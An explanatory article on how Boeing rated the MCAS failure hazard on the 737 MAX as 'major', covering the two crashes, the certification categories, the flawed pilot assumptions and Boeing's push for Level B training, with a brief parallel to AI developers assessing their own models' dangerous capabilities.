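# The Boeing 737 MAX MCAS hazard classification as a precedent for self-assessed AI capability

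## What was MCAS, and what is a hazard classification?

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified in March 2017. It pushes the aircraft's nose down when the nose has risen too steeply into the oncoming air. During development, Boeing had to judge how serious it would be if MCAS did this at the wrong moment, and rated it "major", the second-lowest of four severity categories. Two MAX aircraft later crashed within five months of each other after MCAS acted on false sensor readings. The crashes killed 346 people, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report on an 18-month investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The case bears on artificial intelligence because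 the companies that build the most capable AI models also rate the danger of their own products.

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the sequence using the preliminary accident report. One of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air, read about 20 degrees higher than the other throughout the flight. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns that the wing is about to stall, or lose lift. After the crew retracted the flaps, the tail automatically trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up, but five seconds later the automatic trim started again. The crew extended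 the flaps for almost two minutes, then retracted them, and over the next six minutes the nose-down trim returned more than 20 times. The pilots countered it each time, but only partly the last few times.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 and crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The flight lasted six minutes, compared with 13 for Lion Air 610, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Shortly after liftoff, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right. The first automatic nose-down movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain only partly reversed it. After a second movement, the crew switched off the electric trim. This stopped the movements but left the aircraft out of trim, so the crew had to keep pulling back on the controls to hold it level. About half a minute before impact,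 the recorder shows two brief nose-up trim inputs from the pilots, a sign that the electric trim was on again. Another automatic nose-down movement followed five seconds later, and the aircraft pitched into its dive. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the crash.

The two sensors were faulty for unrelated reasons. A repair shop had miscalibrated a replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, according to the summary of the FAA's review of the MAX (2020). The NTSB found that the sensor's vane on the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft broke off when it struck an object, most likely a bird, and has complained that Ethiopia's final report left out the evidence for this.

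On the flight before its crash, the Lion Air aircraft had the same 20-degree disagreement and the same nose-down movements, but a different crew landed it. Those pilots countered several movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then cut the power to the trim motor, restored it, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut it again for the rest of the flight. A crew could therefore survive the fault, but the hazard rating depended on whether a manufacturer could count on every crew to do so.

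### What MCAS did

The MAX is a new version of the 737 Next Generation, with larger engines mounted higher and farther forward. The NTSB reports that during preliminary design, Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to lift the nose when the angle of attack was already high. As a pilot pulls the nose up towards a stall, the control column should become harder to pull, and FAA rules require a minimum force. In a few flight conditions, such as the approach to a stall, the MAX's column would have felt lighter than the rules permit. The FAA notes that airliners do not normally fly in these conditions, but the rules still cover them, and the MAX would not have met them without MCAS.

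Boeing made aerodynamic changes and added MCAS, an extension of software that already adjusted the tail on the previous model. Boeing first designed MCAS to work only at fairly high speeds, but later extended it to low speeds, where the control surfaces produce less force and the tail must move farther for the same effect.

MCAS moves the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, which pivots through about 17 degrees. The stabilizer's position sets the aircraft's trim, meaning the attitude the aircraft will hold with nobody pushing or pulling on the column. For moment-to-moment control, a pilot moves the column, which works the elevators, smaller surfaces at the back of the stabilizer. The elevators can make up for a stabilizer that is somewhat out of position, but not for one that has moved a long way nose-down.

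As delivered, MCAS activated when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle-of-attack reading from a single sensor exceeded a threshold that varied with speed. Indonesia's accident investigation committee, the KNKT, explains in its final report on Lion Air 610, the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), that the MAX has two flight control computers and that only one ran MCAS on a given flight. The computers alternated between flights, and each used the sensor on its own side. After the crashes, Boeing added a check that stops MCAS from using a reading that differs from the other sensor's by more than 5.5 degrees. On the two fatal flights, the readings differed by about 20 and 59 degrees.

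The MAX should at least have displayed a message to its pilots when the sensors disagreed. The KNKT found that the message worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack indicator. About 20 per cent of airlines had chosen it, but Lion Air was not one of them.

When the reading is high, MCAS trims the nose down by an amount that depends on the angle and the speed. If the angle really is high, the nose drops, the reading falls, and MCAS returns the stabilizer to where it started. The pilots can interrupt and reset MCAS at any time with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. Five seconds after they release the switches, MCAS checks the reading again, and if it is still high, trims the nose down again.

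With a broken sensor, the reading never fell, so MCAS could keep repeating the cycle. Boeing had designed the reset assuming that pilots would trim fully back to neutral each time. MCAS did not account for the stabilizer's current position, so a pilot who trimmed only partway back began the next cycle with the nose lower than before. The FAA identified this accumulation of commands as a separate defect because several together could put the stabilizer too far out of trim for the crew to overcome with the elevators.

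Boeing also disabled an older safeguard while MCAS was active. On other 737s, pulling back on the column stops any automatic nose-down trim. Boeing disabled this cutout because MCAS has to trim nose-down while the pilot is pulling. Pilots could still cut power to the trim motor with a pair of switches on the centre console, but they then had to turn the trim wheel by hand.

### The four hazard categories

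Under section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness code, which covers aircraft systems, the worse the result of a failure, the rarer the failure must be. To apply this rule, a manufacturer carries out a functional hazard assessment. Its engineers list the ways each function can go wrong, including by acting when it should not, and give each one a severity category, called its hazard classification. The classification determines how rare the manufacturer must show the failure to be, and it also drives the requirements for equipment, crew procedures and training.

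The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) contains the current definitions and limits. It is an advisory circular, which is guidance that a manufacturer may follow or replace with another method acceptable to the FAA. The last column of the table multiplies each limit by one million flight hours, roughly what 275 aircraft fly in a year at ten hours a day.

| Category | Effect of the failure | Limit per flight hour | Events allowed in one million hours |
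|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or significantly more work for the crew; possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | 10 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a crew too burdened to be relied on; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | 0.1, or one in ten million hours |
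| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion (10⁻⁹) | 0.001, or one in a billion hours |

These figures are orders of magnitude. The FAA allows a calculated figure to exceed the limit by a factor of two for major failures and a factor of three for the two more severe categories, so a fleet could have 20 major failures in a million hours and still comply. The figure for minor failures is for reference, and manufacturers don't have to prove they meet it. The category below minor, "no safety effect", has no limit.

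Each step up from minor makes the limit a hundred times stricter, so a manufacturer that rates a catastrophic failure as major holds it to a limit 10,000 times too lax.

In certification, a "major" failure is much less serious than a general reader might assume. It increases the crew's workload, reduces the aircraft's safety margins and may injure passengers, but the aircraft lands and everyone survives. The limit allows ten such events in a million flight hours, and pilots are expected to cope with each one. When Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation as major, it was predicting that pilots would manage it, on the assumption that they would recognise the problem and respond at once.

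Boeing certified the MAX under an earlier version of the guidance. The FAA's 1988 circular, *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1A), has only three categories: minor, major and catastrophic. What the FAA now calls hazardous was then the upper part of major, which a flowchart in the circular labels "severe major". The 1988 probability terms are also coarser. A major failure had to be "improbable", a range so broad that the FAA advised manufacturers to agree on an acceptable figure for each one with its certification office. As the NTSB points out, Boeing already used four categories, so "major" in Boeing's papers means only the milder part of the circular's "major".

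The hazard category also affects how far a system may depend on a single part. A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", and in its 1988 circular the FAA does not accept that the failure of one device could be that rare, except in very unusual cases. An MCAS that depended on one sensor would have had great difficulty meeting that standard, so a catastrophic rating would very likely have forced Boeing to change the design. A major failure only had to be "improbable", which is a standard a single reliable sensor can in principle meet.

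Despite the numbers in the table, the FAA calls hazard classification "necessarily qualitative". It rests on engineering and operational judgment, supported where necessary by tests. With MCAS, that judgment was largely about people, because the line between major and hazardous depends on whether the crew can still do its work accurately and completely. That cannot be determined from a sensor's failure rate.

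### Two channels to the FAA

The manufacturer makes the classification and is then supposed to get early agreement from the FAA's certification office. But the manufacturer's own employees also do much of the FAA's checking. Under Organization Designation Authorization, or delegated certification, the FAA lets these employees, called authorized representatives, make certification findings on its behalf while the company pays their salaries. Delegated certification did not catch the error in the MCAS rating.

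The FAA's Flight Standardization Board, which is separate from the agency's certification engineers, decides what extra training pilots need when they move from an earlier version of an aircraft to a new one. Boeing wanted the board to settle on Level B training for the MAX. Pilots can complete Level B training with aided instruction, such as a computer course, and without time in a simulator. A simulator requirement would have cost Boeing and its customers money. The board publishes its conclusions in a report, and a November 2020 revision of that report added training on MCAS.

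The engineering rating classifies how bad an unintended MCAS activation would be, while the training decision determines what a 737 pilot must learn before flying a MAX. Popular accounts often merge the two decisions. A hazard rating can create a need for training, but evidence that Boeing misled the training board is not in itself evidence that it falsified the hazard rating.

AI developers make a similar judgment. Several have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test their models for and what they must do if they find them. These frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as being able to help an untrained person make a biological weapon, at which stronger safeguards are required. A developer that finds its model below the threshold can offer an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it could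 not do the harm even if someone asked it to. That finding spares the developer the stronger safeguards, much as the "major" classification spared Boeing the stricter limits. In both cases, the party that would face the added requirements after a graver finding makes the first assessment. The reliability of a finding that a model is below the threshold depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the most a model can do through better prompts, added tools, repeated attempts or further training. If testers make little effort, a model may fail a test and still have the ability.

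## How did Boeing arrive at the rating "major"?

Boeing first rated the hazard in late 2012, when MCAS could move the stabilizer at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Its engineers simulated the stabilizer movement that a faulty MCAS would cause, and its pilots regained control using the column alone. Boeing concluded from this, and from standard assumptions about how pilots behave, that a trained crew would cope. In March 2016 it raised the limit at low speed to 2.5 degrees and kept the rating. The tests never included the false sensor reading that would trigger MCAS, or the other warnings that such a reading causes.

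### The simulator tests

A functional hazard assessment covers both the loss of a function and its operation at the wrong time. Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as minor. It focused more on what it called "uncommanded" MCAS operation, which it examined in two forms. In one, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down to the limit of its authority, the largest movement the software could order in a single activation. In the other, the stabilizer moved nose-down for three seconds, as it would with a runaway trim motor.

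Satcom Guru, a blog on aircraft systems, reproduces the KNKT's description of the tests. Boeing tested two situations in its engineering flight simulator, a full-motion cockpit known as the E-Cab. The first was wings-level flight inside the "normal flight envelope", the range of speeds and manoeuvres of everyday flying. The second was a wind-up turn, which the pilot steadily tightens so that the angle of attack rises. This turn belongs to the wider "operational flight envelope", which an airliner seldom enters.

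The engineers then moved the stabilizer at the rate and for the duration MCAS would have used. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and they felt the column grow heavier. They let the movement run to the limit of MCAS's authority and beyond before they recovered. They could counter the movement with the elevators alone. They could also trim away the load on the column, and they did not need the switches that cut power to the trim motor.

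Boeing rated uncommanded MCAS operation as major in the normal envelope, where the crew could still control the airplane and only had more work to do. In the operational envelope, Boeing rated it one step higher, as hazardous. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) provides evidence for the higher rating by describing how Boeing handled the "hazardous" condition in its probability calculations. The report comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that the FAA convened after the crashes, with members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities under a former NTSB chairman. The familiar statement that Boeing rated the hazard as major is therefore true only of the normal envelope, although both accident flights began there.

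The FAA has released a copy of the stabilizer safety analysis under the Freedom of Information Act, but it withheld the contents of the hazard table. The public therefore cannot check the ratings in the original document and knows about them only through investigators who saw Boeing's documents.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The simulator showed that Boeing's pilots could recover. To extend this to the airlines' pilots, Boeing relied on assumptions that it uses for the flight controls of all its models. The NTSB lists four of them:

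- Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded movement and can counter it by moving the controls in the usual direction, without a special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to relieve any extra force on the controls, by trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- Pilots follow the procedures they memorised in training to end the failure or limit its effects.

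Boeing's "major" rating depended mostly on the assumption that pilots would immediately relieve the force on the control column. The assumption came from the FAA's flight test guide, which treats heavy control forces after a failure as short-lived because the pilot will trim them away. A pilot can hold a heavy column for a few seconds with little danger, but holding it for several minutes while it grows heavier is more dangerous. Because Boeing assumed prompt trimming, it did not have to consider a force that lasted or built up.

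In a 2019 presentation to the NTSB, Boeing said it had based the major rating on three conclusions. Pilots would readily notice an unintended movement from the trim wheel, the flight path or the force on the column. They could return the aircraft to level flight with the elevators alone or by trimming. If the nose-down movement was continuous, they would recognise a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for it, which was to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, switch off the electric trim and trim by hand.

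The word "continuous" describes a runaway trim motor, but MCAS with a false reading stops by itself after about ten seconds, or as soon as the pilot uses the electric trim. It starts again five seconds after the pilot releases the trim switches. To a pilot, this can look like an intermittent fault, or like one that trimming has just fixed. According to the KNKT passages on Satcom Guru, the crew of Lion Air 610 never identified it as a runaway stabilizer. The crew that had landed the same aircraft the day before took three minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem.

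The flight recorder shows that both Lion Air crews pulled back on the column within two or three seconds, and then trimmed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had judged from preliminary data that the two accident crews did not appear to meet the assumption that pilots would act immediately. The later Indonesian findings suggest a narrower failure on the Lion Air flights, where the pilots reacted to the movement about as fast as Boeing expected but didn't work out what was causing it. The crew of flight 610 also eventually stopped trimming all the way back.

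The NTSB found Boeing's assumptions consistent with FAA regulations and guidance, and noted that the guidance gave manufacturers no clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once. Boeing also had no standard tool for testing its assumptions. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had reported in 2002 that nobody had a method for estimating how likely a pilot was to make an error with a particular design.

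Boeing still had reasons to test them. The regulation on aircraft systems requires the analysis to consider the warnings a crew receives and the corrective action they must take, and it requires a design that minimises crew errors. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing's internal instructions for safe design also called for engineers to try to remove a hazard, or contain it through the design or a warning, before relying on the pilot. With MCAS, Boeing relied on the pilot without first trying those steps.

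### The sensor fault that the tests left out

Boeing told the NTSB that its tests concerned the pilots' response to an uncommanded MCAS movement, whatever the cause. For that purpose, injecting the movement directly seemed enough. But the fault that triggers MCAS also affects other instruments and warnings, which changes how the pilot sees the problem.

The aircraft uses the angle-of-attack reading for its stall warning and to calculate airspeed and altitude. On both accident flights, the false reading set off the stick shaker, the stall warning in the control column. It also triggered alerts that the airspeed readings disagreed and that the altitude readings disagreed. The Ethiopian crew also received a general caution alert. None of this happened in Boeing's simulator tests, where the pilots had three cues that all pointed to the stabilizer, and none of it appears in the stabilizer safety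 assessment that the NTSB reviewed.

The false reading probably made the column heavier too. Satcom Guru explains that the 737 makes the column harder to pull when its stall warning is active, to discourage the pilot from raising the nose further. A pilot fighting a false MCAS activation therefore pulls against both the stabilizer and this added resistance. In its tests, Boeing moved the stabilizer without the false reading, so its test pilots presumably felt a lighter column than an airline crew would.

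Several alerts at once also make it harder to choose a procedure. The earlier Lion Air crew worked through checklists for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer before landing safely. Only the runaway stabilizer checklist would stop MCAS. The NTSB cites research finding that competing alerts can overwhelm a crew and narrow its attention, so that it responds late or deals with the wrong problem first. The NTSB also compares the MAX accidents with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, whose crew saw a succession of failure messages and could not connect them with the blocked airspeed probes that had caused them.

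The NTSB judged that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots. A test with the alerts might not have produced a higher rating, since a Boeing test pilot who knew what was coming might have recovered anyway. But the "major" rating depends on a prediction that the crew will manage, and Boeing tested that prediction without the conditions most likely to prove it wrong.

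Boeing had studied an MCAS malfunction without the accompanying sensor fault. Its single and multiple failure analysis, which traces a fault's effects through the whole aircraft, could have revealed this omission. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing analysed only what it took to be the worst case for angle-of-attack faults, in which one sensor gives no reading and the other gives a false one. Boeing already considered that combination catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. It never analysed the simpler case of one false reading and one correct one, which occurred on both accident flights.

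The rules for derivative aircraft made this easier to overlook. When a manufacturer modifies an existing design, certification concentrates on the changes and the areas they affect. The MAX kept the previous 737's angle-of-attack sensors unchanged, so Boeing carried over its old assumptions about how crews handle a false reading. Those assumptions had a good record. Satcom Guru counts 30 false high readings across many Boeing models in 18 years, with no significant incident before the MAX. On those earlier aircraft a false reading gave the crew misleading warnings, but on the MAX it also caused MCAS to move the horizontal stabilizer.

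The test pilots were unlikely to expose the gap because they knew which malfunction was coming and how to respond, while an airline pilot on a routine flight expects none. The Joint Authorities Technical Review adds that nobody had marked MCAS for extra scrutiny of how crews would interact with it, so Boeing designed no tests of that interaction. When panel members tried the E-Cab in 2019, they found that its hand trim wheel did not reproduce the forces a pilot would feel in the aircraft, where the wheel becomes harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster and further out of trim.

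### The redesign of March 2016

During flight testing, Boeing found that the MAX behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed with the flaps up, and in March 2016 it extended MCAS to cover this. How far MCAS could move the stabilizer now depended on the Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to that of sound. The limit ranged from 0.65 degrees at high Mach numbers to 2.5 degrees at low ones, according to the KNKT as reproduced by Satcom Guru. The 2012 limit had been 0.6 degrees, so the limit barely changed at high speed but became about four times as large at low speed, including just after takeoff, when aircraft are close to the ground.

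Boeing reassessed the hazard and kept the rating, but investigators give different accounts of how. The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in the motion simulator after the change. Indonesia's KNKT found that Boeing had tested uncommanded MCAS operation only to the high-speed limit of 0.6 degrees, not to the new limit of 2.5 degrees. The KNKT account is also inconsistent about the low-speed case, saying both that Boeing evaluated it in the MAX simulator and rated it minor, and that Boeing decided from engineering analysis that it needed no piloted simulation.

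The KNKT and NTSB accounts are consistent if the pilots flew only a short stabilizer movement at low speed and the engineers assessed the full movement on paper. Neither investigation states this explanation outright, but the KNKT notes that three seconds of movement would not reach the low-speed maximum. The NTSB does not claim that anyone flew the full 2.5 degrees, so the more specific KNKT finding stands.

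Boeing reasoned that high speed remained the critical case. Each degree of stabilizer movement has more effect in faster air, and the high-speed version of MCAS had hardly changed, so Boeing considered the 2012 evaluations still valid. Those evaluations had also produced the more severe ratings, and Boeing applied the most severe one to the whole range of speeds. This reasoning is sound for the effect of one degree, but MCAS could now order 2.5 degrees, and Boeing had only analysis to show that four times the movement in slower air was still less severe.

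The safety documents did not keep up with the design. Boeing recorded the MCAS software requirements in lettered revisions:

- Revision C contained only the high-speed version.
- Revision D added the low-speed values during flight testing.
- Revision E was the version in the certified aircraft.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated its system safety assessment after Revision C. The panel saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of later versions of MCAS. The certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment also omitted the extension of MCAS to low speeds, which limited what the FAA could learn from them.

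The KNKT refers to an entry in the requirements document which records that pilots and engineers re-evaluated the hazard in light of the change and kept its classification. However, the safety assessment did not contain the analysis that should have supported this decision.

Boeing's methods made such a gap likely. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing kept its assumptions in internal coordination sheets, apart from the database that held its design requirements. The panel found no clear mechanism for revisiting an assumption when the design that depended on it changed. It also reported a perception that Boeing used hazard assessments to document designs it had already settled, though the assessments are meant to shape the design. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker based on the 767 already had a version of it. But the tanker's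 software used only high-speed values, so it provided no precedent for the low-speed function.

### Four seconds or ten

How far a faulty MCAS moves the stabilizer depends on how soon the pilot stops it. FAA guidance for flight tests often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. The guidance makes test pilots wait before they recover, so that the results do not make the aircraft look safer than it is. The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that manufacturers had turned this guidance into a design assumption that an airline pilot will respond correctly within four seconds.

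MCAS moves the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, or 1.08 degrees in four seconds. Boeing expected a pilot to overcome that movement without trouble. The table uses the same rate for other cases.

| Case | Running time | Stabilizer movement |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation under the 2012 limit | 2.2 seconds | 0.6° |
| Pilot stops MCAS after three seconds | 3 seconds | 0.8° |
| Pilot stops MCAS after four seconds | 4 seconds | 1.1° |
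| Full activation under the 2016 low-speed limit | 9.3 seconds | 2.5° |
| Two full activations without restoring the trim in between | 18.5 seconds | 5.0° |

Under the 2012 limit, and assuming the same rate, MCAS would have stopped by itself after 0.6 degrees, in a little over two seconds. A pilot who needed four seconds to react would have been too late to stop it, but the limit would have protected the aircraft anyway. Under the 2016 low-speed limit, MCAS could run for more than nine seconds, and the movement would be limited to 1.1 degrees only if the pilot stepped in before it was half finished. The pilot's reaction time, which had mattered little before the redesign, became the main safeguard, although the assumption about it had not changed.

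The first MCAS activation lasted ten seconds on each of the two Lion Air flights and nine on the Ethiopian one, as expected when nobody interrupts MCAS and it moves the stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees. No pilot on the three flights stopped it within four seconds.

One reason is that Boeing had disabled the column cutout. On earlier 737s, a pilot who felt the nose drop and pulled back on the column, as almost any pilot would, stopped the runaway without having to diagnose it. Satcom Guru argues that decades of good experience with the short reaction time depended on this cutout. With MCAS, pilots had to pull and also press the electric trim switches within the same few seconds, and Boeing had no service record to show that they would. The Lion Air pilots did pull within two or three seconds, which on an older 737 should have stopped the stabilizer after well under one degree of movement.

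Boeing used a still smaller figure in a related certification test. The regulations require an aircraft to remain controllable when it is out of trim by as much as three seconds of stabilizer movement. Boeing calculated that movement at the normal electric trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second, which gives 0.6 degrees. The faster MCAS rate would have given 0.8 degrees, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that a failure could move the stabilizer at that rate.

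The panel could not find any studies supporting the FAA's guidance on recognition and reaction times, or determine its basis. It traced the three-second figure back to at least a 1968 circular on autopilots, written when crews watched the autopilot constantly. In FAA experiments, some private and other general aviation pilots needed many seconds, and occasionally minutes, to recognise a malfunction and respond. A NASA study found that working airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance gives, even for events they expected. Yet a manufacturer had to justify its recognition time only if it assumed less than one second, so it did not have to show that one second was long enough.

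Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations during development and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed the crew would trim the aircraft fully after each. But if a pilot trimmed back only half of each 2.5-degree movement, the stabilizer would be 1.25 degrees out of position after one cycle and 5 degrees out after four.

After the Lion Air crash, investigators tested successive activations in a simulator. According to the KNKT passages on Satcom Guru, one activation required significant force on the column. After two full activations without restoring the trim in between, one participant called the force "too heavy". On the accident flight, the recorder registered a pull of 103 pounds, about 47 kilograms, by which point the crew could no longer hold altitude. Boeing's judgment was therefore roughly right for a single activation at low speed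 but wrong for repeated ones. The KNKT concluded that Boeing should have reconsidered the effects of the failure for a crew that did not trim enough.

### What a higher rating would have required

For a major rating, Boeing had to show that uncommanded MCAS operation would occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. Satcom Guru gives the same figure as the declared failure rate of an angle-of-attack sensor. By that figure, a single sensor was just reliable enough to support a major rating.

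A hazardous rating in normal flight would have lowered the limit to one failure in 10 million hours. At its declared failure rate, a single sensor would have failed a hundred times too often. According to the blog, Boeing would then have needed two sensors and two separate hardware paths, though this is an engineering judgment and FAA rules do not state it in those terms. The sensors actually fail about once in 10 million hours, by the blog's estimate. If Boeing could have proved that rate, one sensor might have met the limit on paper, but with no allowance for faults elsewhere in the system.

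Even the more favourable estimate does not come close to satisfying the limit for a catastrophic rating. European rules, which the MAX also had to meet, explicitly prohibit any single failure from causing a catastrophic condition.

Boeing had in fact given MCAS a hazardous rating for the operational envelope, and it is fair to ask why this did not force a second sensor. The answer lies in how Boeing calculated the probability. It assumed that an aircraft is in that outer envelope for one part in a thousand of its flying time. It then multiplied this by the chance of an MCAS malfunction:

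1/1,000 × 1/10,000 per hour = 1/10,000,000 per hour

The result met the hazardous limit even if MCAS malfunctioned once every 10,000 hours. This allowed ten times as many malfunctions for the hazardous condition as for the major one, as Satcom Guru points out, so the higher rating added nothing to the design requirements.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this was not a standard way to comply with the regulation. In the panel's view, the figure of one in a thousand was meant to help manufacturers select flight tests, not to relax a limit on failures. Multiplying the two probabilities is also valid only if the events are independent, and a malfunction that keeps pushing the nose down can itself carry an aircraft out of normal flight.

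A safer design would have needed little new equipment. The MAX already had two angle-of-attack sensors. According to Satcom Guru, each flight control computer also contained two processors, one of which could have checked the other. Boeing had used dual inputs and processors for the comparable trim system on the 757 and the 747-400. MCAS could have switched itself off when the sensors disagreed, even though two sensors can't show which one is wrong. Boeing's own assessment rated the loss of MCAS as only a minor failure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no comparison between sensors and no limit on MCAS's authority strict enough to contain a failure.

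Boeing added both protections after the crashes. In its statement on the Lion Air final report, Boeing said that MCAS would activate only once in response to a false reading and that pilots would always be able to overcome its maximum movement with the column. MCAS would also compare the sensors. The revised software no longer depends on a crew recognising the fault within seconds and trimming fully after every activation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted the FAA to check other aircraft for the same weakness by examining whether each "major" hazard that depends mainly on the crew's response could be catastrophic.

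## What did Boeing stand to lose if pilots needed simulator training?

Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of the existing 737 could move to the MAX without a simulator session. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure estimated that if the FAA had required one, Boeing might have owed Southwest Airlines, its first US customer for the MAX, nearly $400 million. Other airlines would have wanted compensation too, and the MAX would have entered service late. Boeing signed the Southwest contract in December 2011, almost a year before it first rated the MCAS hazard. Its staff then spent nearly five years making sure the FAA would settle on Level B training, which doesn't require a simulator.

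### The choice to update the 737

In 2011 Boeing faced a new competitor in the Airbus A320neo, a version of the single-aisle A320 with more fuel-efficient engines. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737, and before the first crash it had become the best-selling jet in Boeing's history.

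An update also saved money on pilots for airlines that already flew the 737 Next Generation (NG). If the two models were similar enough, the same pilot could fly an NG in the morning and a MAX in the afternoon. Boeing sold the MAX on this basis. In March 2014, it told Ethiopian Airlines in slides that pilot training would be limited to Level B, with a small note that certification was still pending. In a press release that July, Boeing left out that note and said NG pilots would not need a simulator course.

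The FAA was still two years from deciding. In April 2015 an official at Rockwell Collins, an aerospace supplier, wrote to ask the FAA whether it had an agreement with Boeing that allowed the claim. According to the House committee, the FAA had no such agreement.

### What the training levels mean for an airline

The FAA has five levels of differences training, from A to E. At Level A, pilots read a bulletin or highlighted pages of a manual, and nobody checks what they retain. Level B is for systems whose procedures differ only slightly. Pilots attend a lecture, watch a presentation or take a computer course, then pass a short test, which can be a self-test on the computer. The requirements rise through Levels C and D to Level E, which calls for a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself.

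Level B training costs an airline little, since the FAA estimated that a pilot could finish the approved MAX course in about two hours. A simulator requirement is expensive mainly because simulators are scarce. In January 2020 there were 34 full-motion MAX simulators in the world. Southwest had three for nearly 10,000 pilots, and American Airlines had one for its 4,200 pilots who flew the 737.

The three-hour session that one airline considered in 2017 gives a rough idea of the delay. If two pilots shared each session and the simulators ran 20 hours a day on nothing else, Southwest would need about eight months to train all its pilots, and American more than ten. Airlines also use simulators for routine training, so the real time would be longer, and the House committee thought it could take years.

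A simulator requirement would have been worse for the first customers. The company that builds MAX simulators for Boeing announced its first delivery in November 2017, when Malindo Air had been flying the MAX for almost six months and Southwest for one month. Under Level E, early customers might have had to train pilots in the aircraft or leave it parked. In February 2015 Mark Forkner, the Boeing technical pilot who dealt with the FAA on training, warned the heads of the MAX programme that anything above Level B would be "unrecoverable" for the first airlines because of simulator availability.

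### The Southwest contract

In 2019, Southwest described to Congress two terms of its agreement with Boeing. Boeing would pay Southwest $1 million for each MAX it delivered if the airline's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably "due to any reason". Separately, if the FAA required a simulator or more than ten hours of training, Boeing would reimburse the direct training costs beyond ten hours. Popular accounts instead tie the $1 million per aircraft to an FAA requirement for simulator training.

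The first part alone gives the following exposure:

| Aircraft counted | Number | Payment at $1 million each |
|---|---|---|
| In Southwest's fleet when the FAA grounded the MAX | 34 | $34 million |
| Fleet plus firm orders | 280 | $280 million |
| Fleet, firm orders and options | 395 | $395 million |

The last row appears to be the source of the House committee's "nearly $400 million". It includes 115 aircraft that Southwest had the right to buy but had not ordered. It also assumes that a simulator requirement would have triggered the $1 million payment, which is uncertain. If a pilot could spend three hours in a simulator and then fly both models interchangeably, Boeing might have owed only the extra training costs. The estimate is therefore near the upper end for the first part of the deal with Southwest.

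It leaves out every other customer, though. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, told congressional staff that missing Level B would have delayed the aircraft's entry into service while airlines waited for simulators. He thought the larger effect would have been compensating the airlines "in some manner". No public total exists for what Boeing would have paid.

Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, both said they had no part in negotiating the Southwest contract and knew little about it, but they did know about the training target. Teal called Level B a "design objective", and in May 2013 he told senior staff that the MAX had to stay within 16 hours of Level B training. That limit was looser than the Southwest contract's terms, so a 12-hour computer course would have met the engineers' goal and still cost Boeing money.

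The target also affected the design. The House committee found that Boeing left out a synthetic airspeed indicator, a backup that estimates airspeed from other data, partly because it might have led to simulator training. In March 2014 a senior employee worried about some new cockpit alerts for the same reason. The employee wrote that Boeing had told all its customers to expect no more than Level B training, and that going back on this would have "very severe consequences for the MAX program".

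### How Boeing described MCAS

Teal's May 2013 email listed 14 open issues and mentioned MCAS under pilot training. The concern was indirect, because adding MCAS had led to an autopilot change that might count as a difference between the models. Seven years later, Teal told congressional staff that he did not recall MCAS ever being a concern for Level B.

Later that month, a group of employees discussed what to call MCAS. In a 21 May entry in Boeing's compliance database, they first noted that "every new buzzword" would require changes to manuals and training. They proposed dropping the name MCAS and covering the function under "revised speed trim". Speed trim was the NG software that MCAS extended.

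In an email of 7 June summarising the outcome, an employee wrote, "If we emphasize MCAS is a new function ..." The group decided to use the name MCAS only inside Boeing and to describe the system to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. It planned to present it the same way to the European regulator. The group put the plan to one of Boeing's authorized representatives, who agreed.

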